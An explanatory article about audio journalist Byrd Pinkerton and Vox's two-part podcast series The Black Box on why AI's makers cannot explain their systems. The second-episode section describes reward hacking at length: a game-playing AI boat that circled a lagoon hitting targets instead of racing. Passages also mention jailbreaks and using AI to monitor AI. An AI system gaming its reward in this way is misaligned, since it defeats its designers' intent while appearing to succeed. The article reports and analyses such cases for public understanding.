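# Byrd Pinkerton and Vox's podcast reporting on AI black boxes

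## Byrd Pinkerton's work at Vox and part in the AI episodes

Byrd Pinkerton is an audio journalist at Vox, an American news site known for explanatory reporting, and works on its science podcast *Unexplainable*. In July 2023 the podcast released *The Black Box*, a two-part series on artificial intelligence. The title refers to a system that people can observe without understanding what happens inside it. The first episode is about why the makers of AI systems such as ChatGPT cannot explain how those systems work, and the second is about the risks of relying on them anyway.

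Noam Hassenfeld, then the host of *Unexplainable*, reported, produced and narrated both episodes of the series and wrote their music. Pinkerton helped to edit the first. The arguments in the series therefore come from Hassenfeld and the interviewees. Pinkerton's one known AI story is a much older short piece for public radio, from 2016.

### From radio archives to Vox

Pinkerton has a B.A. in German and Media & Aesthetics from Princeton University, according to a biography on the *Unexplainable* page of the podcast directory Podchaser. Podchaser is a third-party source, so the degree warrants a little caution. The radio work is easier to check. Pinkerton's author page at WNYC, the New York public radio station, describes Pinkerton as a summer intern in the station's archives and lists five episodes of the series *Backtrack* from August 2015, which drew on old broadcasts. One covered a 1938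 run of radio dramas about immigrants' contributions to the United States, and another covered a 1940s docudrama about rehabilitating criminals through prison pig farms and plastic surgery.

Pinkerton then became a news assistant at NPR, the national public radio network, producing pieces for programmes such as *Morning Edition* and writing for the education desk. The stories that WNYC lists from the first eight months of 2016 fit that job. Most are about schools, universities and books, including the medieval roots of the university, the hidden costs of a degree, and a Latin dictionary that scholars began in 1894 and had only brought as far as the letter N. One is about a man who spent thirty years hunting hoverflies. In February Pinkerton wrote about whether computer classes should cover more than coding, and in August about bias in AI.

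At Vox, Pinkerton produced and reported for *The Impact*, a podcast on the effects of public policy, and for *Future Perfect*. The Podchaser biography credits Pinkerton with "three seasons" of the two shows, which could mean three of each or three in all. It also mentions episodes of the Vox podcasts *Today, Explained*, *Reset* and *Worldly*.

### The 2016 story on biased software

NPR published the AI story on 12 August 2016, and the Missouri station KBIA carries it under the title *He's Brilliant, She's Lovely* (2016). The story is about the word embedding, a tool that turns words into numbers so that a program can work with the relations between them. Each word becomes a point in a space (here, one with 300 dimensions), and related words lie close together. Pinkerton's example is a technology company that receives thousands of résumés a day. A plain search for "computer programmer" finds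 only the résumés with that exact phrase. A search that uses a word embedding can also move up résumés that mention JavaScript or a coding bootcamp.

An embedding learns the relations between words from human writing, such as the articles on Wikipedia and Google News, and it picks up the prejudices in that writing. Adam Kalai, a researcher at Microsoft, and his colleagues found these prejudices by giving an embedding the words "he" and "she" and having it produce other pairs with a similar relation. Some results were merely odd, such as "she" is to "he" as "pregnancy" is to "kidney stone". Others were prejudiced. The embedding paired "brilliant" for men with "lovely" for women, and a male "computer programmer" with a female "homemaker". If the résumé search used that embedding, it would rank women's applications at the bottom, even though nobody had written a rule about women. Pinkerton added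 that applications from black candidates would also rank low, because the articles contain racial bias as well.

Kalai's group proposed a way to reduce gender bias in word embeddings. The method places words along a line from feminine to masculine. It moves words like "nurse" and "computer programmer" to the neutral point, but leaves words like "mother" and "uncle" where they are because gender is part of what they mean. The group published the technique but deliberately did not publish a cleaned-up embedding, because Kalai did not think computer scientists should decide which biases are bad. Some biases are useful. An advertiser may want to tell men from women when placing certain health advertisements, and a researcher may want to keep the biases in order to study them.

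Pinkerton's story closes with Kalai's worry that people use embeddings as "a black box piece of code", plugging them into larger programs without considering the biases they contain. In the 2016 story, the embeddings are a black box mainly because their users do not examine them. Kalai's group did examine them, found a specific fault and worked out how to correct it. The 2023 series is about systems that even their makers cannot explain in that way.

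### The two podcasts

*Unexplainable* started in 2021 and covers what science does not yet know. A typical episode presents an unanswered question and researchers' competing attempts to answer it. In 2024 the podcast's listing on Apple Podcasts, Vox's *Unexplainable* (2021), named Hassenfeld as host and Pinkerton, Meradith Hoddinott and Mandy Nguyen as reporters. By 2026 Vox's *Unexplainable* listing named Hassenfeld, Julia Longoria, Pinkerton and Hoddinott as the team, without singling out a host. The show had also grown from one episode a week to two.

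*Future Perfect* has a more practical purpose. Vox launched it in 2018 to cover the most critical issues of the day through the lens of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and time. The podcast's first episode, *How to save a stranger's life* (2018), was about its host Dylan Matthews, who had given a kidney to a stranger. The Vox writer Kelsey Piper later gave a talk looking back on *Future Perfect*'s first year.

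No known credit connects Pinkerton with a *Future Perfect* episode on AI. Vox's current description of the show lists the control of "new and potentially dangerous technology" among its main subjects, along with saving lives and addressing world poverty. The description from the third season has fighting global warming in place of that phrase. That season was eight episodes about meat, which Matthews presented with Sigal Samuel. Vox's notes for the *Future Perfect* episode on how factory farms could start a pandemic list Pinkerton under "Featuring". Pinkerton did not produce every episode on the feed, as Vox named Sofi LaLonde as producer of a later one about removing carbon dioxide from the air.

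*Future Perfect* is linked to *The Black Box* through Piper and Samuel rather than Pinkerton. Hassenfeld interviewed Piper for both episodes and Samuel for the second.

### Who made *The Black Box*

The first episode came out on 12 July 2023, and the second, Vox's *The Black Box* (2023), subtitled *In AI we trust?*, came out on 19 July. *Today, Explained*, Vox's daily news podcast, reran the first on 1 September under a blunter title, *We don't know how AI works…* (2023). The written credits for that rebroadcast are the source for Pinkerton's part. Hassenfeld read the second episode's credits aloud at the end, and they appear in the automatic transcript on Podchaser's page for *The Black Box* (2023).

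| Work | First episode | Second episode |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and production | Noam Hassenfeld | Noam Hassenfeld |
| Editing | Brian Resnick, Katherine Wells | Brian Resnick, Katherine Wells |
| Help with editing | Byrd Pinkerton, Meradith Hoddinott | Meradith Hoddinott |
| Fact-checking | Serena Solin, Tien Nguyen, Mandy Nguyen | Tien Nguyen |
| Mixing and sound design | Cristian Ayala | Vince Fairchild, with help from Cristian Ayala |
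| Music | Noam Hassenfeld | Noam Hassenfeld |

Editors in audio journalism usually review drafts of a story and suggest changes to its structure, wording and emphasis. Resnick and Wells edited both episodes, and Pinkerton and Hoddinott assisted them on the first. The credit does not show which passages Pinkerton worked on or what changed as a result. It is good evidence that Pinkerton knew the episode well before its release, but it reveals little about Pinkerton's views on AI, since editors routinely improve arguments they would not make themselves.

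Pinkerton's name comes up in the second episode only as part of a joke, not as a production credit. *Unexplainable* was then running a comic serial in its closing credits. After thanking the people who had worked on the episode, Hassenfeld said that Mandy Nguyen might be a werewolf and that Pinkerton was sitting in a dark room at the Octopus Hospital, listening to a prophecy that only a bird could ensure the survival of the species. The prophecy ended, "You are that bird, Pinkerton." The transcript spells Pinkerton's first name "Bird".

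### *Good Robot* and Pinkerton's own subjects

Vox returned to AI at greater length in March 2025 with *Good Robot*, a four-part series hosted by Julia Longoria and made by the *Unexplainable* and *Future Perfect* teams. The first part, *Good Robot #1*, is about a thinker who warned about AI before most people were interested in it. The second is about who is responsible when a robot does harm, the third about a parable of a drowning child and the moral movement that grew from it, and the fourth about what ordinary people can do. The series also ran on the *Future Perfect* feed, and TED's podcasts shared the first part with their listeners. Pod Engine's *Future Perfect* listing dates the last three parts to 15, 19 and 22 March. Longoria is the only maker named in the episode descriptions. Pinkerton belonged to one of the two teams behind the series, but that alone doesn't show that Pinkerton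 worked on it.

The stories that do carry Pinkerton's name are mostly about the natural world. QOSHE's *Byrd Pinkerton*, a page that collects Pinkerton's Vox articles, lists three from 2025: one on fungi that turn other creatures into zombies, one on how sensitive Greenland's ice is to warming, and one on the disease that killed millions of sea stars and the scientists who found its cause. Pinkerton's audio work that autumn was similar. According to the podcast-summary site StationLM, Pinkerton hosted and reported an *Unexplainable* episode in November 2025 on whether animals grieve, interviewing three researchers with different views. In October, Pinkerton brought a mystery about dying freshwater mussels to the show's quiz episode and hosted another episode on why people enjoy being afraid.

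Pinkerton has made no known public statement about the risks of AI. Her only known connections to the subject are the 2016 story, which reports Kalai's opinions, and the 2023 editing credit.

### Basic terms

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose inner workings they do not understand. The black boxes in the two episodes are neural networks, which are programs that compute their output through many layers of simple arithmetic. The arithmetic uses adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these automatically until the network does better on a measured goal, so no programmer chooses their values one by one. A large language model, such as the models behind ChatGPT, is a neural network trained to predict text, and it has billions of parameters or more. Interpretability research tries to work out what a neural network computes inside and why it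 gives the outputs it does. The alignment problem is the difficulty of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers want, in a way they would accept. One way a system can go wrong is reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score, as a pupil might by memorising the answer key.

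## The first episode: why AI's makers cannot explain how it works

The first episode of *The Black Box*, the one Pinkerton helped to edit, is subtitled *Even AI's creators don't understand it*. Hassenfeld sums it up at the start of the second episode, saying that experts often do not understand how modern AI systems work or what they might be able to do (transcript on Podchaser). Sam Bowman, a professor at New York University who also does research at the AI company Anthropic, makes the most detailed case for this. Hassenfeld (2023) published an edited version of their conversation alongside the series, titled *Even the scientists who build AI can’t tell you how it works*.

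### Deep Blue and AlphaGo

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, weighed more than a ton and could evaluate 200 million positions a second, according to OODA Loop's *We Don’t Really Know How A.I. Works. That’s a Problem*. But its method was easy to explain. Its makers programmed it to simulate play up to 12 moves ahead, give each resulting position a value, and use those values to pick the best next move.

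Bowman uses Deep Blue to show what it means to understand a program. He says a programmer can explain what each part of its code does in a few sentences at most. One part, for example, works out what would happen seven moves ahead. No human could do the arithmetic at Deep Blue's speed, but its programmers knew what the arithmetic was for.

AlphaGo, the program that Google DeepMind built to play the board game Go, is harder to describe in this way. Programmers wrote the search through possible moves, as Deep Blue's makers had done, but neural networks picked out promising moves and scored the resulting positions. Nobody specified for the networks what makes a Go position good. They learned from more than 30 million moves by expert players and then from millions of games that AlphaGo played against itself, according to the business site Founding Fuel.

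In March 2016 AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, before an audience that DeepMind's *Go to Zero* (2019) puts at more than 200 million. AlphaGo startled the experts with move 37 of the second game. AlphaGo could estimate how likely a human was to play each move, and it put the chance for move 37 at one in 10,000, according to Gigaom's *AI Minute*. Lee's own winning move in the fourth game got the same figure. The programmers could look inside the system and see how unusual move 37 was, but the estimate didn't explain why the move was good.

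People can sometimes learn from such a system. Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, had chess grandmasters solve puzzles based on ideas from AlphaZero, a later program that taught itself chess. The grandmasters got better at the puzzles, though it was hard to tell how fully they understood the ideas, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026).

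### Skills that nobody planned

AlphaGo's makers at least knew what they were building it to do, whereas large language models such as ChatGPT start from a much vaguer goal. Developers give the network long texts from the web, one word at a time, and have it guess the next word by assigning probabilities, such as perhaps 20 percent for "the" and 20 percent for "of". The developers know which word comes next, so they can correct the guess. Bowman says this takes months and millions of dollars' worth of computer time, and produces "a really fancy autocomplete tool". Test users then rate whole responses, and further training makes the ones they liked more probable.

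A small network trained this way learns little more than that "the" might come before a noun. Larger ones learn to rhyme, program or write a passable school essay. Developers use the same code for all of them, but run it for longer and on more computers with more data to train the larger ones. A lab that spends tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on a new model is therefore investing in a "mystery box", a phrase Hassenfeld takes from Bowman's work.

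Bowman gave an example in What's Your Problem's *The Mystery at the Heart of ChatGPT* (2023), a podcast interview with the journalist Jacob Goldstein. When OpenAI released GPT-3, an earlier relative of the models behind ChatGPT, it was bad at some kinds of arithmetic. Months later, users discovered that they could improve its answers by adding the words "let's think step by step" to a question. The model would then work through the ones, the tens and the hundreds before giving a total, which was very often right. The same words helped with logic puzzles and some ethics problems. This required no retraining, because the ability was already in GPT-3's parameters when OpenAI released it, but the people who built the model did not know it was there.

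Bowman says that GPT-4, when OpenAI first trained it, could do a decent job of guiding a layperson through building a biological weapons lab. OpenAI had not intended this, and then spent months trying to stop the model from doing it.

### Bowman's two unknowns

Bowman collected these points in a 2023 paper, *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, and went through most of them with Goldstein. According to the paper, models predictably get more capable as companies spend more on them, but specific important behaviours tend to emerge unpredictably. A developer can therefore be fairly confident that a bigger model will do more than the last one without knowing which new things it will do.

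In the interview with Hassenfeld, Bowman names two "connected big concerning unknowns". The first is what the models are doing internally: "We built it, we trained it, but we don't know what it's doing." With only tiny exceptions, researchers could not look inside a model and say which concepts it used or what knowledge it contained. The second is how to control the models reliably. Developers can nudge a model towards the behaviour they want, but they find out whether this worked by releasing the model and watching.

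Developers lack control over their models partly because they don't understand them. If they could read a model's knowledge from its parameters, they could check for dangerous knowledge before release. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a similar point in 2025 about jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving answers its developers meant to block. He wrote that developers can discover jailbreaks only by trial and error, but that a way to look inside models might let them block all jailbreaks systematically.

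### Does GPT-4 grasp some physics?

Researchers also disagreed about how to interpret the surprising abilities. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2023 paper by Sébastien Bubeck and his colleagues at Microsoft, describes their tests of an early version of GPT-4. In one test, they asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail stably. ChatGPT's older model suggested balancing the eggs on the nail. GPT-4 proposed arranging the eggs in a three-by-three square on the book, laying the laptop across them, and putting the bottle and then the nail on top. That answer seems to take into account that eggs roll and break, and that nine of them can share a load. The radio programme This American Life, which published a unicorn that GPT-4 had drawn for Bubeck, asked whether such systems had begun to understand concepts and to reason.

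Sceptics reply that the training data already contained the information. People have written a great deal about eggs, weight and balance, and a model could piece together a sensible answer from those texts without understanding physics. In a conversation published by Scientific American, an interviewer raised a general version of this objection with the science writer George Musser. He accepted that one can always connect a model's response to its training data, but he was impressed by the ability to pull separate things together.

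The stacking puzzle does not show which of these views is right, because under either one a good model will sometimes answer it well. One of the eight points on Bowman's list is that brief interactions with language models are often misleading. He applies it both to people who think a model is sentient after one conversation and to people who think it is stupid because it misread one simple story. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, discusses an older warning on Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why*. In the early 1900s, a horse seemed to do mathematics but was reacting to small, unintended movements by the people who questioned it.

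Experiments on a model's internal workings are better evidence. Bowman told Goldstein about research in which a model reads a story about characters walking around a house. Researchers can find a part of the network that registers that Susan is in the living room. If they flip its value from positive to negative, the model continues the story as though Susan were somewhere else. This is good evidence that the model keeps track of the rooms and uses that record to choose its words. But evidence about the layout of a house does not show that GPT-4 understands whether eggs can hold up a laptop. Bowman adds that models still handle hard or subtle cases badly.

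### Why training does not produce an explanation

A very small network is enough to show how people can build something that works without learning how it works. Suppose the task is to recognise when exactly one of two inputs is 1, where each input is either 0 or 1. Logicians call this "exclusive or": one or the other but not both. The following network, a standard kind of textbook illustration, does the job:

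h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

Here x1 and x2 are the inputs, y is the output, and h1 and h2 are intermediate values. The expression "max(0, …)" turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The network has nine parameters. Six are weights, which multiply values: 1 and 1 in each of the first two lines, and 1 and −2 in the third. The other three are biases, one added to each line: 0, −1 and 0.

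| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y = h1 − 2·h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

With a little patience, a reader can work out the rule from the numbers. h1 is the number of inputs that are 1. h2 is zero unless both inputs are 1, in which case the weight of −2 cancels the count.

A person can choose these nine numbers by hand. Training would look for suitable numbers in a different way:

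1. Engineers choose the layout (two inputs, two intermediate values and one output) and start with random numbers as parameters.
2. The training program runs an example, such as 1 and 1, and measures how far the output is from the right answer, 0.
3. For each parameter, the program calculates whether a slight increase would make the error larger or smaller, and moves the parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error.
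4. The program repeats this with other examples until the errors are very small.

Engineers understand all four steps, but none produces a statement such as "h1 counts the inputs". The program only measures whether the outputs are right, so it will accept any of the many sets of nine numbers that give the right outputs. For example, if h1 = max(0, x1 − x2), h2 = max(0, x2 − x1) and y = h1 + h2, the four answers are the same but the method is different, because h1 now detects the first input without the second, and h2 detects the second without the first. Someone who knew the layout, the training procedure and every output still couldn't tell which method a trained network used without examining its parameters.

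A large language model has too many parameters for a person to examine one by one. At one parameter a second, 100 billion would take more than 3,000 years. Bowman estimates that even if a person could explain a piece of the network by staring at it for a few hours, explaining all of it would require everyone on Earth. The table above covers all four combinations of two inputs that can each be 0 or 1, but a language model has too many possible inputs to check this way. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^47 ten-word passages.

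Researchers need to know what they are looking for, so more time and more people would solve only part of the problem. A reader who already knows the idea of "exclusive or" can recognise it in the small network, but Bowman says that researchers did not have concepts to match the neurons of a language model. They could follow a word through the network and report that it made one number bigger and another smaller, but "you could keep saying that for twenty years" without learning where the system was reliable. Bowman compares training to growing a decorative hedge, which a gardener can clip into shape without knowing the plant's biology. Martin Wattenberg, a language model researcher at Harvard, makes much the same comparison with a tomato plant in Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025).

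### What "nobody knows how it works" means

People who say nobody knows how AI works may be making any of three claims, some of which were truer than others in 2023.

AI's makers know how to build and train these systems. Companies keep some details secret, Bowman told Goldstein, but the basic idea is public and many of the building blocks date from the 1980s or even the 1960s. The theory, however, is incomplete. MIT Technology Review (2024) reported that researchers were still trying to explain why deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, works so well, since many of their observations conflict with classical statistics.

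If they mean that nobody knew what the trained parameters were computing, they are largely right. The representation of Susan's house was one of a few exceptions.

The remaining claim, that nobody knew what the next model would be able to do, is partly right. In 2023, Bowman expected that a language model would eventually discover something no human had found, but said he had no good guess about what it would be. He was right about the general direction. By 2026, Mitchell was discussing AI-assisted breakthroughs in mathematics on *The Joy of Why*.

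Much of the disagreement over whether engineers understand these systems comes from confusing access to a model's internals with understanding them. A writer for IBM who set out to learn how language models work, without ever having written a line of code, concluded that "we actually can see inside" them. Henry (2026), in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, argues more carefully against calling them black boxes. He distinguishes being unable to look inside a model from not yet fully understanding what is there, and points out that anyone who holds a model's parameters can read its internal state layer by layer. Henry is right about that, but someone can read the numbers without understanding them. In his own comparison, scientists have had the complete wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons since the 1980s, and they still argue about what it does and why. Henry would not call the worm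 a black box, but in the sense that gives the series its title, the term still fits a language model whose every parameter is available to read.

Some people have even said that the problem no longer exists. If Anyone Builds It's *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* reports that Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, told a US Senate forum that it had been solved, then later admitted under questioning that this was not true. That page is by strong critics of AI development, but the AI companies' own leaders support it on this point. "We do not understand how our own AI creations work," Amodei wrote in an essay quoted in AFP's *Inner workings of AI an enigma* (2025). *AI creators race to understand their creations* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) found AI's makers still admitting that they did not fully understand their systems. But *Explosive Document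 Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* (Landymore, 2026) reports on an essay arguing that researchers can precisely map how models "think", a claim that depends on research done since the episode.

Another reply is that a lack of understanding is normal in a new technology. At the start of the second episode, Hassenfeld accepts that engineers do not always know exactly how their inventions work at first, but he says AI is different because researchers often cannot predict its results and cannot steer it very well. This is a difference of degree. Doctors used aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out its main mechanism, and they were slow to learn that it can help prevent heart attacks. But aspirin has a limited number of effects on the body, whereas people can give a language model any text they like. The ordinary phrase "let's think step by step" brought out an ability that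 the model's makers had missed.

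## The second episode: the risks of relying on AI that nobody understands

In the second episode, *In AI we trust?*, Hassenfeld asks what can go wrong when people rely on systems they do not understand. He thinks AI can do serious harm without becoming superintelligent, so he soon moves on from his opening examples, film villains such as HAL and the Terminator. According to the transcript on Podchaser, a small boat in a video game better illustrates what worries many researchers.

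### The boat that never finished the race

Most people who play the racing game CoastRunners try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who then worked there, describe training an AI system to play the game by reinforcement learning. With this method, a program tries actions, and training makes the ones that earn more reward more likely. The reward was the game's score, which they assumed would reflect how well the boat raced.

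The system learned to steer into an isolated lagoon and turn in a large circle, timing its movement to knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat kept catching fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but on average it scored 20 percent more than human players.

An example with invented numbers shows how circling can score more than finishing the race. If each target is worth 100 points and a boat can hit 30 of them on its way to the finish, a perfect race earns 3,000 points, however fast the boat goes. If each circuit of the lagoon earns 300 points, a circling boat passes that total on its eleventh circuit.

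DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as an example of reward shaping, which means rewarding a system for steps toward a goal. This makes learning easier, but it can change which strategy is best unless the rewards are "potential-based". In the simplest potential-based scheme, each position on the course has a value, such as the distance covered so far, and the boat earns the change in value each time it moves. A boat that circles back to where it started loses as much as it gains, so it earns nothing for the circuit.

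Clark and Amodei suggested other remedies, including having the system imitate human players or people rate its performance. They thought that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling. They also warned that such methods could fail. For example, a system trained on racing games with only a small penalty for leaving the road might wrongly conclude that leaving the road doesn't matter much when the stakes are higher.

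Hassenfeld uses the boat to introduce the alignment problem, in which designers reward something they can measure instead of what they want. The world has loopholes, as the game does, and designers cannot anticipate them all, so a system may do harm while scoring well. He compares this to making a wish with an overly literal genie. He adds that the harm could go unnoticed. The boat doesn't show this, since Amodei saw the problem when he came back to check on it, so Hassenfeld needs cases from outside the game to support that claim.

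### Amazon, Uber, Google and Libya

Amazon began building software to review job applications in 2014. Hassenfeld says that the company trained it on ten years of résumés, that it learned to prefer men, and that Amazon "never actually used" it in the real world. His source is Reuters, where *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) drew on five people familiar with the project. They described 500 models for different jobs and locations, each recognising some 50,000 terms from past résumés. Most of those résumés came from men. The software marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed".

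This is a case of biased data, close to the danger Pinkerton described in the 2016 story about word embeddings. But "never actually used" is closer to Amazon's account than to that of Dastin's sources. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. The sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone, and Amazon did not dispute this. The tool also often recommended unqualified people, and its results were almost random by the time Amazon shut the project down.

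Hassenfeld's account of Uber needs a larger correction. He says the company left jaywalkers out of the training data for its self-driving cars, "and then a car killed a pedestrian". The pedestrian was Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, traced the failure to Uber's design of the system. The software gave each object a label, such as "vehicle" or "bicycle", and used the label and the object's previous positions to predict where it would go. Its predictions did not allow for pedestrians crossing a road away from a crosswalk. Whenever a label changed, the software also discarded the object's previous positions.

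| Seconds before impact | Label for Herzberg | Prediction or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between standing still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; system plans to steer around it |
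| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; system recognises an emergency |

Even then the car did not brake hard. Uber had programmed it to wait one second in an emergency, in case of a false alarm, and not to brake hard at all if doing so could no longer prevent the crash. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking. The company was relying on the human operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone.

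The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* says that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians." Better training data might have made the labels more consistent, but Uber would still have had to change the rules about goals, previous positions and braking, which it later did. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software identified Herzberg correctly and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

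The Google Photos case fits Hassenfeld's description better. In 2015 the app labelled a Black software developer, Jacky Alciné, and a friend as gorillas. The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023) cites two former Google employees who blamed a shortage of photos of Black people in the training data and said that too few employees had tried the feature before its release. A Google executive, Yonatan Zunger, said at the time that the app used to tag people of all races as dogs, according to IBTimes UK. So the app had a wider problem telling people from animals, which missing data probably made worse for people with dark skin.

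The Libyan case is different, because nobody has shown that the machine malfunctioned. Hassenfeld says a UN panel determined that an autonomous Turkish drone "may have killed Libyan soldiers" without a human ordering it to fire. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) wrote that retreating forces were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by unmanned combat aircraft or by autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, which was programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. But the drone also has a manual mode, and the panel did not explicitly say that it had killed anyone, as KPBS (2021) pointed out. Hassenfeld's "may have" is therefore fair, but "determined" overstates the panel's finding.

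In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), the law professor Hitoshi Nasu argues that the debate over whether this was the first such death misses the important questions. One is whether a drone that hunts retreating soldiers can recognise those who are wounded or trying to surrender. He also argues that commanders remain accountable for the weapons they use, including autonomous ones.

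Of these cases, only the boat is reward hacking, and opacity is not known to have caused any of them. Even if Amodei had understood every number in the boat's network, the scoring rule would still have favoured the lagoon. The NTSB could follow what Uber's software did to a tenth of a second. But opacity does make some systems harder to repair. Amazon neutralised the terms it had identified but could not be sure that its models would not discriminate in other ways. Google stopped its app from labelling anything as a gorilla, and the block was still in place eight years later. Google may simply have been cautious, since one computer scientist told The New York Times that the software could perhaps tell the difference by then.

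### Why institutions hand over decisions anyway

Kelsey Piper begins by pointing out that it is cheaper to have AI screen thousands of job applicants, or decide on salaries and dismissals, than to pay people to do it. A company may decide the savings are worth it even if it knows that its system will sometimes behave like the burning boat. Hassenfeld notes that in 2023 investors were heavily subsidising systems such as ChatGPT, so the low prices might not last.

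Piper's next reason is competition. If firms that use AI can undercut those that pay people, the cautious firms lose customers, and much of the economy may end up consisting of companies that use AI to make almost all their decisions. Armies also fear falling behind, like soldiers on horseback facing an enemy with guns. Competition explains more than cost does because it applies even to people who fully understand the risks. A general who distrusts autonomous weapons may still want them if an enemy is about to have them.

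The war in Libya gives this some support. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya called the advanced military technology that Turkey introduced "a decisive element" in one side's defeat in the west of the country. But that technology included frigates, air defences, electronic jamming and remotely piloted aircraft, so the victory is weak evidence about the value of letting a weapon choose its own targets.

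The last reason is that AI can find solutions that people would miss. Piper mentions brilliant moves in Go, and Hassenfeld adds that a Google system predicted the structures of almost all known proteins. He also says the US Department of Defense was studying whether AI could help soldiers decide which of the wounded to treat first. The cybersecurity expert Matt Devost suggested a use that leaves the decision to people. Intelligence analysts might write their own assessment and then ask an AI how that assessment was wrong.

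Piper worries that once AI advice has worked well for a while, people will stop checking it. They will follow even odd recommendations, assuming that the system has detected something they missed, as experts had learned to do with AlphaGo. An odd but brilliant move in a game can only affect who wins, but an odd recommendation followed in the real world may have side effects that nobody has considered. Piper says the systems are so opaque that "we can't even ask the AI" about the risks. Opacity matters more here than in the earlier cases because it removes an ordinary way of checking advice.

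The Uber crash is better evidence for this scenario than for the claim about training data. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. It called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a machine less carefully when it usually works. Research in other fields has found that people are worse at noticing failures in systems that seldom fail. Uber had made complacency more likely by removing the second operator from its cars and rarely checking what the remaining one was doing.

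The operator had stopped watching, though, whereas Piper imagines people who look at a strange recommendation and accept it. Amazon's recruiters looked at the software's rankings but didn't rely on them alone. That is only weak evidence against Piper, because the software was never good enough to deserve much trust.

### Trusting people or misbehaving machines?

Hassenfeld concludes that the most likely catastrophe has less to do with the Terminator than with people relying on AI in more and more ways. Piper leaves more room for other dangers. She describes her scenario as one that comes "before we get into" AI that is deliberately adversarial.

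The episode's cases mostly support Hassenfeld's view, since none involved a machine that meant harm. In Tempe, Uber's software misidentified what was in front of the car, and the company had removed or neglected several safeguards that might have caught the mistake.

These cases are weak evidence about whether AI could turn hostile, though. Software that ranks résumés or labels photographs could hardly have plotted against anyone, so the fact that it didn't cannot rule out a danger from more capable systems.

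An AI can also be dangerous when it isn't hostile and nobody has misplaced their trust in it. The boat had no ill will, and Amodei did check on it, but by then it had learned a strategy that nobody wanted. Amodei himself compares the boat to a passenger ferry, where checking afterwards would have been too late.

### Sigal Samuel's political remedies

Samuel, who covers AI and ethics for Vox, first considers two technical remedies, interpretability and using AI to monitor AI, and doubts that either is an easy solution. She then turns to politics and asks why companies can release AI without the kind of approval that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires for medicines.

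Hassenfeld answers that the FDA has agreed-upon tests for drugs, whereas researchers often learn what an AI system can do only after its release. If experts don't know what a system can do, a company may be unable to prove to a regulator that it is safe. This objection is strong for a general chatbot, which people can use for almost anything, but weaker for a system with one job. After the Uber crash, the NTSB recommended that Arizona require developers to submit an application before testing automated cars on public roads, including a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators. A developer can write such a plan even if it can't fully explain its software or prove that the software will never fail.

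In 2023, Samuel pointed to the European Union as a model for regulation. It was preparing to make companies show that AI products in high-risk areas were safe, which could mean checking for bias or keeping humans involved in running a system. Hassenfeld objects that governments have a poor record of holding big technology companies to account. OpenAI and others were publicly asking for regulation, and Samuel gives the cynical reading that, like Facebook earlier, they may support rules that leave them in control of their data and free of outside auditors.

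Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale, and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). But the EU has postponed the part of its law that Samuel praised. The duties for high-risk systems will now start in December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The law counts software for screening job applicants as high-risk, so a tool like Amazon's would not yet have to meet those duties.

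Hassenfeld also mentions an AI researcher's call in Time magazine for an indefinite ban on AI research. Samuel thinks a ban would sacrifice too much, including new medicines and economic growth that might reduce poverty. She would rather slow AI development. Developers could stop making AI more powerful for a few years, or continue their research but release the results more slowly. Governments could help by restricting access to powerful chips, or by giving more money to academic researchers, who are under less pressure to make a profit.

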